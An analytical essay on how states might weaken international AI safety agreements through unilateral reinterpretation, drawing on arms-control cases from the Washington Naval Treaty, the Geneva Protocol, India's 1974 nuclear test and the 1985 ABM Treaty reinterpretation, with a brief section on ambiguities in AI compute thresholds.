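# How states could weaken AI safety agreements by reinterpreting them instead of withdrawing

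## What reinterpretation is and why a state might prefer it to leaving

In September 2025 the US State Department announced that it would review requests to export large drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 export agreement that now has 35 members, puts these drones in the same category as complete rockets, and members apply a strong presumption of refusal to exports in that category. Kuramitsu reported in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025) that the United States stayed in the regime and still described it as an important part of its security policy.

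Reinterpretation here means that a state announces or acts on a new reading of an agreement without the other parties' consent, while remaining a party itself. It differs from several other ways of escaping an unwelcome obligation. A state that withdraws leaves openly under the exit clause, usually after a notice period. A state that cheats accepts the common reading in public but secretly violates it. In an open breach, a state stops meeting its obligation without claiming that the agreement allows it to. An agreed amendment changes the text itself, with the consent of the states it binds.

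Reinterpretation can be hard to distinguish from suspension or cheating. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, has a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. In February 2023 President Putin nonetheless announced that Russia was "suspending" its participation. According to Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box*, Russia based its case partly on the general law of treaties, which in narrow circumstances lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The United States called the suspension illegal and held that Russia remained bound. Although Russia stayed a party and offered a legal defence, this was not reinterpretation, because Russia disputed whether it still had to perform the treaty rather than what the treaty's limits meant. The difference between reinterpretation and cheating is a matter of timing, since a state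 can act in secret first and offer its new reading only when another party finds out.

### How states are supposed to read a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. These rules are also customary international law, which develops from the general practice of states, so they apply to countries that never joined the Convention, including the United States. They do not strictly govern a voluntary arrangement such as the missile regime, but governments argue about such arrangements in much the same terms.

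Article 31 requires a treaty to be read in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty, such as agreed statements, which parties record alongside a treaty to settle what its terms mean. The reader must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about meaning, and any subsequent practice that establishes such an agreement. A word has a special meaning only if the parties intended one. Article 32 adds the negotiating record as a supplementary means of interpretation. A reader may use it to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning if that reading is "ambiguous or obscure" or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

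A government that wants a new reading can stress the ordinary meaning of the text where the wording is loose, or the treaty's purpose where the wording is strict. It can also declare a term ambiguous, which lets it draw on the negotiating record, where delegations will have made many statements that never reached the text. None of this is improper in itself. The Convention treats interpretation as a single exercise and does not rank the elements of Article 31, so two competent lawyers can reach different conclusions.

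Subsequent practice matters most here, because a state creates it by acting on a new reading. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) reproduces conclusions on the subject by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. Practice has its full weight only if it reflects a common understanding that the parties know of and accept. One party's practice alone is a supplementary means of interpretation, like the negotiating record, and its weight may depend on how clear, specific and repeated it is. But silence from the other parties may count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". A state that announces a reading, acts on it for years and meets no objection can therefore strengthen its legal case. The Commission did set a limit, concluding that states have not generally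 recognised that practice can amend a treaty, as opposed to interpreting it. The parties will dispute where interpretation stops and amendment begins.

### Who decides, and what an injured party may do

The rules prescribe a method of interpretation but don't settle whose interpretation prevails. *A Quiet Revolution in the Making* (Zarbiyev 2023) points out that no formal instrument allocates that authority among states, courts and expert bodies. Lawyers long treated a joint interpretation by all the parties as conclusive. That is less certain now that the Commission has concluded that such joint agreements "are not necessarily legally binding".

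Where no court has jurisdiction, each state interprets the treaty for itself. The international lawyer Leo Gross called this autointerpretation in 1953 and distinguished it from the power to decide. A state may form its own view of what a treaty requires, but it can't bind the other parties to that view, because that would place them under its jurisdiction. According to Gross, a dispute over interpretation may stay unsettled for a long time, or permanently. *Judicial Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, a legal analysis on the website of New York University's Jean Monnet Center, discusses Gross's argument and treats autointerpretation as inevitable in practice but of little normative value. It cites the US reinterpretation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union as a notable recent case.

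If a treaty provides for binding adjudication, a court's ruling legally settles disputes over its meaning, and a state that still follows its own reading commits a violation. States know this, so when the stakes are high they often choose panels that can only make recommendations. Arms control treaties tend to rely on a standing consultative commission, where the parties discuss compliance and ambiguous cases. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission had two members and could settle a question only if both agreed.

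A party that believes another's new reading violates the treaty can invoke Article 60 of the Vienna Convention if the breach is material. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty is bilateral, the injured party may terminate it or suspend all or part of it. If it is multilateral, the other parties may do the same by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any of the other parties may also suspend its own obligations if a material breach "radically changes the position of every party". Arms limits fit that description well, because one state's extra weapons affect the security of all the others.

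The procedure for invoking Article 60 is slow. A party must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, any of them may start a conciliation that ends in a non-binding report. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach and still agrees, expressly or by its conduct, that the treaty remains in force can lose the right to invoke that breach. The non-defecting parties, those that keep to the original reading, usually want the treaty to survive, but by insisting that it remains in force they risk losing their right to suspend it.

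Countermeasures are the other remedy. The International Law Commission's draft articles on state responsibility (2001) describe them as acts that would normally violate an obligation but that an injured state may take to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. The treaty remains in force throughout. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and its response must be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The state may suspend a different obligation from the one the wrongdoer breached, although the response is more likely to count as proportionate if the two are closely related. These conditions do not apply to unfriendly acts that violate no obligation, such as ending a voluntary aid programme, which a state may take at any time.

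The Arbitral Tribunal's *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) arose from a real dispute about what an agreement meant. Under a 1946 agreement with France and a later exchange of notes, American airlines could fly from the US west coast to Paris via London. In 1978 Pan American began moving its passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. The agreement prohibited such changes on French or US territory but did not mention third countries. France considered the change forbidden and stopped passengers from disembarking in Paris. The United States proposed arbitration the next day. By the end of the month it had also ordered a ban on French flights to the west coast via Montreal, but the ban never took effect because the two governments agreed to arbitrate. The Tribunal accepted the American reading and found the ban lawful. In judging whether the ban was proportionate, it weighed the importance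 of the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses. It also warned of escalation and advised states to treat a countermeasure as "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness" of their opponent.

According to an editorial note published with the award, countermeasures seem to be available against minor breaches, which Article 60 does not cover. That makes them the more natural response when a state reinterprets a single term, but they are risky. A state takes countermeasures "at its peril", in the Commission's words, and if its view of the breach proves wrong, it becomes the wrongdoer. The United States was vindicated in 1978 because a tribunal later agreed with its reading of the 1946 text. Most arms control disputes never reach a tribunal, so the injured state cannot get that confirmation, and the reinterpreting state can denounce any response as the first real violation.

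### The price of each course

A government that dislikes a limit can comply with it, reread it, cheat or leave.

| Course | What the state gains | What it pays or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The continued restraint of the others | The full burden of the limit |
| Reread | Immediate relief from one obligation, while the rest of the agreement continues | Protest, countermeasures, and other parties that adopt the new reading too |
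| Cheat in secret | Immediate relief, while the others comply in ignorance | The cost of concealment and, on discovery, a plain breach |
| Leave | Lawful freedom from the whole agreement | Compliance during the notice period, often a public justification, and the loss of the others' obligations towards it |

Much of the difficulty of leaving a treaty depends on how the treaty is written. In *Terminating Treaties*, Helfer (2012) reports that the most common exit clauses require twelve or six months' notice. All obligations continue during that time, and the departing state stays responsible for earlier breaches after it leaves. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention presumes that a party cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice. A 2010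 study that Helfer cites found no exit clause in more than half of the security agreements in its sample.

Most treaties let a state withdraw without giving reasons, but arms control treaties are an exception. Under the ABM Treaty, a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests", and it had to tell the other side what those events were. New START had the same test. The withdrawing state judges for itself whether it has met the condition, though *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes the jurist Egon Schwelb as saying that it must judge in good faith. Withdrawal is therefore legally easy but politically harder, because a government has to tell its allies and its own public that the country's supreme interests are in danger, when its actual complaint may be that one clause blocks one programme.

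Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal also has to cover the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. No such rule applies to reinterpretation, so a state can use it to escape a single obligation while keeping its seat on the consultative body and still benefiting from the inspections and data that the other parties owe it.

The main drawback of reinterpreting a limit loosely is that rivals can adopt the same looser reading. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that fear of a response in kind does more than legal status to keep states within arms limits. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. That evidence comes from wartime, however, and an open violation is easier to recognise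 than a disputed reading in peacetime, so reinterpretation may draw a weaker or slower response.

Helfer's theory of exit explains why drafters do not simply rule out withdrawal. He treats exit clauses as a kind of insurance against an agreement that turns out badly. Because states can leave, more of them join, and they accept deeper commitments. The option to leave also encourages them to face changed circumstances openly, when they might otherwise remain parties and commit violations in secret. But if exit is easy, a state may leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will invest less in the treaty. Drafters therefore have to make exit neither too easy nor too hard. If they make it too onerous, Helfer warns, they may get no agreement, or else "widespread violations if the costs of compliance rise unexpectedly".

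A simple model extends this to reinterpretation. Let *C*, *R*, *S* and *E* stand for the total burden on a state of complying, reinterpreting, cheating in secret and leaving, and suppose that the state chooses the option with the smallest burden. Drafters who lengthen the notice period or require stronger reasons for leaving raise *E* without changing the others. A state for which *E* was lowest now turns to the next lowest. If that is *C*, the stricter clause has worked, but if it is *R*, the state reinterprets the agreement instead of withdrawing. In this model, making exit harder makes reinterpretation more attractive relative to leaving, so drafters who raise *E* should also raise *R*. Helfer discusses violations in general and does not single out reinterpretation, so this prediction is an inference from his theory and not one of his findings.

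His figures cannot settle the matter because they don't explain why exit is rare. Of 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004, states had denounced 191, or 3.5 per cent, at least once. They might seldom leave because they would lose too much, because complying demands little, or because they have quieter ways out. The prediction is that states reinterpret agreements when they would lose much by leaving and withdraw when they would lose little. The drone decision fits this only in part. The missile regime is voluntary, so the United States could have left without violating a treaty, but it reinterpreted the regime instead. Presumably the value of the other members' restraint deterred it from leaving, rather than anything the drafters wrote. Arms control since the 1920s offers a fuller test. A state that reinterprets a treaty it could easily leave, or reinterprets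 it and then leaves anyway, would count against the simple version of the prediction.

### The case for rereading

Some one-sided reinterpretations deserve consideration, because technology changes faster than treaty text and a literal reading can defeat a rule's purpose. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. Germany used canisters in its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, and Lamberth and Scharre note that this was technically allowed. If a government had announced in 1914 that the ban also covered canisters, it would have been reinterpreting the text without anyone's consent, but in a way that served the ban's purpose. Drafters can sometimes avoid this problem. The later ban on blinding lasers applies to weapons designed to blind and sets no power threshold, so it also covers new types of laser designed to do so.

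The State Department made an argument of this kind in 2025, when it told Congress that missile export controls "must keep pace with the speed and scope of technological developments", as Kuramitsu reports. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an analysis from the Washington policy institute CSIS, called the change "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient". More than one administration has favored looser drone rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* records that President Biden kept his predecessor's 2020 relaxation. However, any party with something to sell or build can argue that technology has changed, and the argument deserves more trust when a state's new reading tightens its own obligations than when it loosens them.

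Formal amendment is often too slow to be a realistic alternative. Unless the treaty has its own procedure, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to notify every party of a proposed amendment, and each party has the right to take part in the negotiation. The amendment does not bind parties that decline to join it, so members can end up under different sets of rules. Domestic approval is another obstacle. Johnson judged that the US Senate was unlikely to consent to a successor to New START even if negotiators produced one.

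Some new readings of a treaty become generally accepted. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for substantive decisions of the Security Council. An abstention is not, on its face, a concurring vote, but the Council came to accept decisions on which a permanent member had abstained, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice described that practice as generally accepted. The Vienna rules allow a reading that begins with some of the parties to become the agreed meaning. A treaty that ruled this out entirely would be more likely to fail when circumstances changed.

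### What an AI agreement would limit

An international agreement on AI safety could limit the computation used to train a model, the specialised chips that perform it, the models themselves or certain lines of research. Drafters are drawn to computation because it can be counted. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications, and a compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. A common estimate for a language model multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵. The relation between FLOP and danger changes as methods improve. If the computation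 needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a run of 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the threshold, would match one that had needed 10²⁵. Developers also improve models through post-training, the further training that follows the first large run, and an agreement that limits "training" may leave open whether those operations count. Chips can also do integer arithmetic, which a literal reader might exclude from a count of floating-point operations. Lamberth and Scharre observe that the term "AI" is itself ambiguous. A party that wanted a looser limit could therefore argue over what to count without disputing the number.

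## Naval guns, tear gas and a "peaceful" explosion, 1922 to 1978

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number and weight of the largest warships and the calibre of their guns. Little more than a year after signing it, the United States and Britain disagreed about the angle to which a battleship could raise its guns, which the treaty did not mention.

### Raising the guns, 1923 to 1936

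The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), bound the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It capped replacement tonnage in capital ships, the largest class, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5-5-3. With a few listed exceptions, no power could start building a new capital ship for ten years, so a navy that wanted stronger battleships had to improve the ones it already had.

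The treaty also allowed a power to reconstruct a retained ship only to provide "means of defense against air and submarine attack", and to add no more than 3,000 tons. With exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship, a power could not alter the side armour, or the "calibre, number or general type of mounting" of the main guns. The treaty created no standing body to settle what these words meant. A power could call a conference if it thought that changed circumstances affected its naval security, but in peacetime no power could withdraw from the limits before the end of 1936, and ending the treaty on that date required two years' notice.

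Thirteen of the eighteen American battleships could fire only about 20,000 yards, because their designers had not expected aircraft to report where the shells fell. With aircraft spotting, a ship could fire effectively at more than 30,000 yards. The US Navy therefore wanted to modify the turrets of all thirteen so the guns could point higher and fire further, and Congress approved $6.5 million for the work.

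Part of the case for doing so was a mistake. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had said in a speech at New Haven that Britain had increased the elevation of the turret guns on many of its ships. In March 1923 the British government replied that it had not changed the elevation on any capital ship since the ship entered service. Hughes publicly corrected himself and explained that he had relied on the Navy Department (New Zealand Herald, 1923), but the Navy kept its plan.

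Britain considered elevation a major alteration, which the treaty prohibited. Hughes considered it a minor one, which the treaty allowed, and Japan agreed with him. The treaty listed the prohibited changes to main guns, and elevation was not among them, which favoured the American reading. But it also banned reconstruction in general, except to defend against aircraft and submarines, and increasing the range of the main guns served neither purpose. Since the treaty never defined "reconstructed", a careful reader could have defended either position.

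In March 1923, before the treaty had entered into force, the British ambassador "earnestly" appealed to the State Department to leave its guns unchanged and gave an assurance that Britain would do the same, according to the Otago Daily Times report *The American Navy* (1925). But when a member of parliament asked in May whether the government would make friendly representations to Washington and Tokyo, a minister answered that it did not contemplate doing so (Hansard, 1923). By July 1924, however, the Foreign Office confirmed that the government had told the United States that raising the guns would breach the treaty, and that it was now telling Japan (Hansard, 1924).

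The American government was divided. In April 1923, Dominion's *Gun Elevations* (1923) reported that the Navy Department would not yield, while Hughes did not think the treaty ruled out the change but feared that other countries would take it as a signal to do the same. By June, naval officials were saying they would prefer to consult the other signatories first. In *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*, President Coolidge (1924) said that he would surrender no right the country had under the treaty, but that he was "very loath" to make European governments spend money on their navies, partly because they owed money to the United States. He had not seen the British protest, and wondered whether Britain had lodged it merely "to save any right they might have". That would have been sensible, because silence can later count as acceptance.

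Congress took up the question in January 1925. Hughes wrote to the House naval committee that increasing the guns' elevation would not violate the treaty but might encourage competition. The Secretary of the Navy, Curtis Wilbur, testified that British guns outranged American ones by about 1,500 yards, but that he could not recommend the programme because of the administration's economy drive. The next day Coolidge (1925), in *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*, said that the issue was not whether "a technical construction of the treaty" gave the United States the right to make the change. He believed that the treaty depended on public support for arms limitation, and that using such a right would erode that support. The Senate then voted 45 to 22 against considering the funding. New Zealand Times' *Gun Elevation* (1925) reported that the chairman of the Senate's naval committee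 said it could not act while a foreign government's protest was pending.

The restraint lasted about three years. *U.S.A. Sea Power* (Poverty Bay Herald, 1927) described a committee report that revived the proposal after the House had defeated it again, on the theory that foreign building programmes had upset the treaty ratios. In December 1927 the House voted money to raise the guns of two ships, the *Nevada* and the *Oklahoma*, on condition that the work did not conflict with the treaty. The condition let members approve the change without deciding whether it was legal. The Spectator (1927) called the vote a bad sign and recalled that the original American proposal had rested on a "wholly false belief" about British ships. The US government had to repudiate that belief again in January 1928.

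The refitted *Nevada* and *Oklahoma* could raise their guns to 30 degrees, and the Navy later modified other battleships as it modernised them. Japan increased the maximum elevation of its own ships' guns during refits in the late 1920s and the 1930s. In 1934 Britain began to convert 15-inch turrets from 20 degrees to 30, during a rebuild of the *Warspite* that continued after the treaty ended. The permissive reading had prevailed in practice, though no conference ever adopted it. The treaty survived the dispute and ended in 1936 because Japan, which wanted parity with Britain and the United States, had given notice two years earlier.

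The episode partly supports the prediction that states reinterpret agreements they cannot easily leave. The United States could not lawfully leave the treaty in peacetime before 1937, and it did reinterpret the text. But for almost five years it claimed a right and chose not to use it, because its leaders expected other countries to respond in kind.

### Tear gas and the Geneva Protocol, 1925 to 1975

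The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The equally authentic French text uses *similaires* ("similar") instead of "other". A ban on all "other" gases includes tear gas, but if the ban covers only similar gases, a government can argue that tear gas, which makes soldiers' eyes water for a few minutes, is too different from gases that suffocate them. The Protocol doesn't define its terms, and it has no consultative body or withdrawal clause.

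Britain tried to remove the doubt in 1930. In a memorandum to the League of Nations commission preparing a disarmament conference, it said it read the Protocol as covering tear gas and asked other governments for their views. France, the Soviet Union, Italy, Japan and several others agreed. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, objected that governments would hesitate to give up using tear gas against an enemy when their police used it against their own citizens. The United States had signed but not ratified the Protocol, so his objection was not a disagreement among the parties.

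The question became urgent in Vietnam. American aircraft sprayed herbicides on forests and crops there from 1962, and from the mid-1960s American troops used large amounts of CS, a strong tear gas. The US government maintained that the Protocol covered neither practice, and it repeated Gibson's point about the police. Critics answered that the comparison failed because police use the gas to disperse crowds, whereas troops in Vietnam also used it to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers into the open, where they could be shot. Critics also feared escalation, since an army under a gas attack may not know which gas it faces and may reply with something worse. The escalation argument is the stronger one for a broad ban, because it holds even if CS is as mild as its defenders claimed.

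In December 1969 the UN General Assembly answered with resolution 2603 A. It declared that international law, as embodied in the Protocol, forbade the use of any chemical agent in international armed conflict for its "direct toxic effects on man, animals or plants". That wording covered both tear gas and herbicides. The vote was 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions. Australia, Portugal and the United States voted against, and Britain abstained.

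The United States denied that the Assembly could interpret a treaty by majority vote, and it had a good legal case. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one could not count as an agreement among all the Protocol's members because two of them, Australia and Portugal, had voted against it. The resolution was more useful as evidence of what most governments thought the law was.

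Seven weeks later Britain moved in the other direction. On 2 February 1970 the Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, told the House of Commons that the 1930 statement was still British policy but did not cover CS. He argued that CS, unlike the tear gases available in 1930, did no significant harm except in wholly exceptional circumstances, and that it was less toxic than the smoke screens Britain had never regarded as banned. Police had used CS in Londonderry the previous August. The Protocol applies only to war, so it did not restrict the police, but the government would have faced an awkward comparison if it had accepted that CS was banned in war.

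Stewart left Britain's 1930 reading formally intact. He continued to accept the category it covered, but took CS out of that category by classifying it as a new technology. The chronology weakened his argument, because two American chemists had first made CS in 1928, although Britain developed it as a riot-control agent only in the 1950s. His argument also replaced a test that anyone could apply, whether a substance was a tear gas, with a judgement about how much harm is significant. A government that wanted to use some other irritant could make the same judgement.

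Opposition at home changed American policy more than the vote in New York did. President Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate in August 1970 with the understanding that it did not cover riot-control agents or herbicides. The Foreign Relations Committee declined to proceed on that basis and asked him to reconsider. The deadlock lasted until late 1974, when the Ford administration offered a compromise. The administration kept Nixon's interpretation of the Protocol but renounced, as national policy, the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. It also renounced the first use of riot-control agents, except in "defensive military modes to save lives", such as rescuing downed airmen or controlling rioting prisoners of war.

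The Senate gave its consent in December 1974. President Ford put the policy into Executive Order 11850 on 8 April 1975, and the United States deposited its ratification two days later. It joined the treaty with its own reading in place, whereas Britain had reinterpreted an agreement it already belonged to. The compromise resembled Coolidge's position on the guns, in that the government gave up most of a practice without conceding that the treaty required it to. States took up riot-control agents again in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans them as a method of warfare but allows them for policing.

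### India's explosion and Canada's reactor, 1956 to 1978

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, as development aid. India promised to use the reactor and any products resulting from its use "for peaceful purposes only". One of those products was plutonium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. The agreement did not define "peaceful", and it gave international inspectors no right to check India's compliance.

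The omission was less careless than it now looks, because at the time the United States and the Soviet Union both ran programmes to use nuclear explosions for civil work such as digging canals and releasing gas. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised its members a share in the benefits of such explosions. But it also barred members without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose, because a device that can move earth can also destroy a city. India refused to join the treaty, so the ban did not apply to it.

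Canada anticipated the problem. On 1 October 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wrote to Indira Gandhi, his Indian counterpart, that Canada would inevitably reassess its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied facilities or material to develop a nuclear explosive device. Gandhi replied that the two governments' obligations were mutual and that neither could change them alone. She saw no need to interpret the agreements in light of a hypothetical event. In effect she accused Canada of trying to reinterpret a 1956 promise by reading into it a rule that states had written down only in 1968. The United States, which had supplied heavy water for the reactor, had given India a similar warning in 1970.

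On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Indian officials also stressed that the uranium fuel was India's own, but this was a weak argument because India's promise covered everything the reactor produced. Their argument from the word "peaceful" was stronger, because the 1956 agreement had not excluded civil explosions and the nuclear powers were still conducting them. The agreement's purpose weighed against this reading, as did the fact that India had known for more than two years how its supplier understood the term.

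Canada suspended its nuclear assistance four days after the test. It then negotiated for two years over safeguards, the inspections and accounting that show whether a state has diverted nuclear material. Canada ended the cooperation permanently in May 1976. The United States reacted much more mildly in public in 1974, despite its own warning.

Canada also joined the other main exporters to change the terms of future sales. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 1977 there were fifteen, and they agreed on common guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in February 1978. Under these guidelines, a buyer of listed nuclear items had to accept safeguards on them and formally assure the supplier that it would not use them for "any nuclear explosive device". This wording closed the gap left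 in 1956, because a buyer could no longer defend an explosion as peaceful. But the guidelines were not a treaty, and each government applied them through its own export laws.

Despite these measures, India kept CIRUS running until 2010, used its own engineers to finish a power reactor that Canada had been helping to build, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Losing foreign supply slowed its civil programme and made it more expensive. India did not test again for 24 years, but it is hard to say how much of that restraint came from the suppliers and how much from domestic politics and fear of wider sanctions.

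### Protest, majority vote and control of supply

Britain's protest over the guns took almost no effort and delayed the United States for several years. It worked because the US government was already reluctant to spend the money and a Senate committee was willing to wait for an answer. Its effect faded once Congress believed that other navies were pulling ahead. Britain also weakened its legal objection by later raising its own guns.

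The General Assembly's vote recorded the majority's reading and made the American position look isolated, but Britain still exempted CS less than two months later. The United States gave up most uses of tear gas and herbicides only when a Senate committee withheld approval of the Protocol, which the administration wanted.

Canada could penalize India directly because India still needed fuel, parts and expertise. This leverage depended on a few suppliers acting together, which may also matter for advanced AI chips. It did little about what India already had, and the most durable result was the new wording, which bound later buyers but did not cover India's existing plutonium. Canada's leverage had been greatest in October 1971, when Gandhi declined to accept its interpretation, but Canada kept cooperating for another two and a half years.

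## The 1985 rereading of the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty defined its central term, whereas India could call its 1974 explosion peaceful because its agreement with Canada never defined the word. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty's definition covered only the technology of 1972. Under this reading, the United States could develop and test space weapons that its own officials had previously described as prohibited.

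### What the treaty limited

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other by keeping enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a first strike. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) explains that missile defences threatened this arrangement because a country that could shoot down the other's surviving missiles would have less reason to fear retaliation. Its rival would then build more missiles to get through. The two governments therefore agreed to limit the defences in the ABM Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972. The US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. The treaty had no expiry date, but either party could leave on six months' notice.

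Article I banned a nationwide missile defence. Article III let each country protect two places with fixed, land-based systems, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States chose a missile base in North Dakota and shut down its system there in 1976. Article IV allowed development and testing at agreed test ranges.

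On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that could destroy ballistic missiles before they reached American or allied soil. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers, particle beams and small rockets that destroy a target by colliding with it. Many of these weapons would have to be in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. The ABM Treaty did not restrict research, and in June 1985 the State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) still described the programme as "wholly compatible" with it. But engineers could not find out whether the space weapons worked without testing them in space.

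### The disputed text

Article II defines an ABM system by its purpose, "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". It then describes the system as "currently consisting of" ABM interceptor missiles, ABM launchers and ABM radars.

In Article V, each party promises "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" that are based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. The article makes no exception for new technology.

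The heads of the two delegations initialled Agreed Statement D and six other agreed statements on the day of signature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) reproduces all seven. Statement D's stated purpose is "to insure fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy" ABM systems except as Article III allows. If systems "based on other physical principles", with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars, are "created in the future", "specific limitations" on them would be subject to discussion in the Standing Consultative Commission and to agreement under the amendment procedure.

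The two readings are named for how much freedom they give the parties, so the narrow reading bans more than the broad one.

| Provision | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article II | Defines ABM systems by what they do, and lists the components of 1972 as examples | Covers only systems made of the listed components |
| Article V | Bans the development and testing of all mobile and space-based ABM systems | Bans this only for the technology of 1972 |
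| Agreed Statement D | Confirms that neither party may deploy new technology at its permitted sites without an amendment | Is the only rule for new technology, and restricts only its deployment |

### Whether the definition covered future weapons

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for the broad reading in congressional testimony, in the *Harvard Law Review* and in written reports. He considered Article II ambiguous and thought it more reasonable to read it as covering only systems that serve the stated function and "currently consist of the listed components". On this reading, a laser in orbit that could destroy a missile would fall outside Article II because it is not an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar, so the ban in Article V would not apply to it.

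In *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, Irish (1986), a law professor, found the broad reading more plausible overall but rejected this step. Irish pointed out that Sofaer's version needs an "and" that the text does not contain, and that the functional definition is wide enough to include new technology. Irish also argued that a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could hardly do so if it covered only old weapons. Irish concluded that, without Agreed Statement D, the text would favour the narrow reading.

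Abram and Antonia Chayes, who answered Sofaer in the *Harvard Law Review*, also defended the narrow reading, as did John Rhinelander, who had been legal adviser to the American negotiators. Rhinelander added that in 1972 the Soviet Union was good at producing existing defences in large numbers, while the United States was better placed to invent new ones. On the broad reading, the Soviet Union had accepted a permanent ban in the area where it was strong and left the United States free to develop and test in the area where the Soviet Union was weak. Rhinelander called that absurd. His argument is good evidence of what the treaty was for, although governments do sometimes sign lopsided agreements.

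### Whether Agreed Statement D would otherwise be superfluous

Sofaer's second step is more persuasive. If Article II already covers lasers, then Article III already forbids each country to deploy them, and Statement D seems to repeat the prohibition. Lawyers presume that every provision of a treaty has some effect. Statement D would clearly have an effect if the articles did not cover any new technology. On that reading, a party could develop and test such systems wherever it liked, because Statement D restricts only deployment and refers to the possibility that someone might "create" them. This argument changed Irish's mind about the treaty as a whole.

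Supporters also made two arguments from the treaty's wording. Holmes and Weinrod (1987), in *Weighing the Evidence*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, observed that some provisions mention only deployment while others also mention development and testing, so the drafters knew how to restrict testing when they wanted to. McConnell (1987), in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, presented to the Senate the findings of its Foreign Relations Committee's Republican staff, who noted that Article V also bans rapid-reload launchers but does not mention lasers, which can fire continuously. This omission is evidence of what the drafters had in mind, but a general rule can cover cases its drafters did not imagine.

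Defenders of the narrow reading answered that Statement D still served a purpose under their reading. Article III bans new technology only by implication, because it lists the interceptors, launchers and radars that a party may deploy and forbids the rest. Statement D makes the ban explicit. It also provides a test for new devices, under which a device counts as a component if it can substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar, but not if it only assists one. The negotiators had also agreed on Statement D before they settled the final wording of Article III, so it was not redundant when they wrote it.

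The word "created" fits the narrow reading too. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted on keeping the right to develop and test fixed, land-based lasers, and the treaty allowed this. A party could therefore lawfully create a new kind of ABM system, and the two governments needed to decide what would happen next.

The broad reading also fits poorly with the wording of Statement D. The statement calls future devices "ABM systems" and refers to their "components", the same terms that Article V uses. Its stated purpose is to ensure that the parties obey Article III, but deploying a laser could not violate Article III if that article did not cover lasers. Sofaer weakened his position further in 1987 by accepting that both parties had believed that Articles I, II and III together barred the deployment of new technology. If "ABM systems" includes lasers in Article III, it is hard to see why the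 same phrase should exclude them in Article V. The broad reading removes the awkward overlap between Statement D and Article III only by giving "ABM systems" two meanings.

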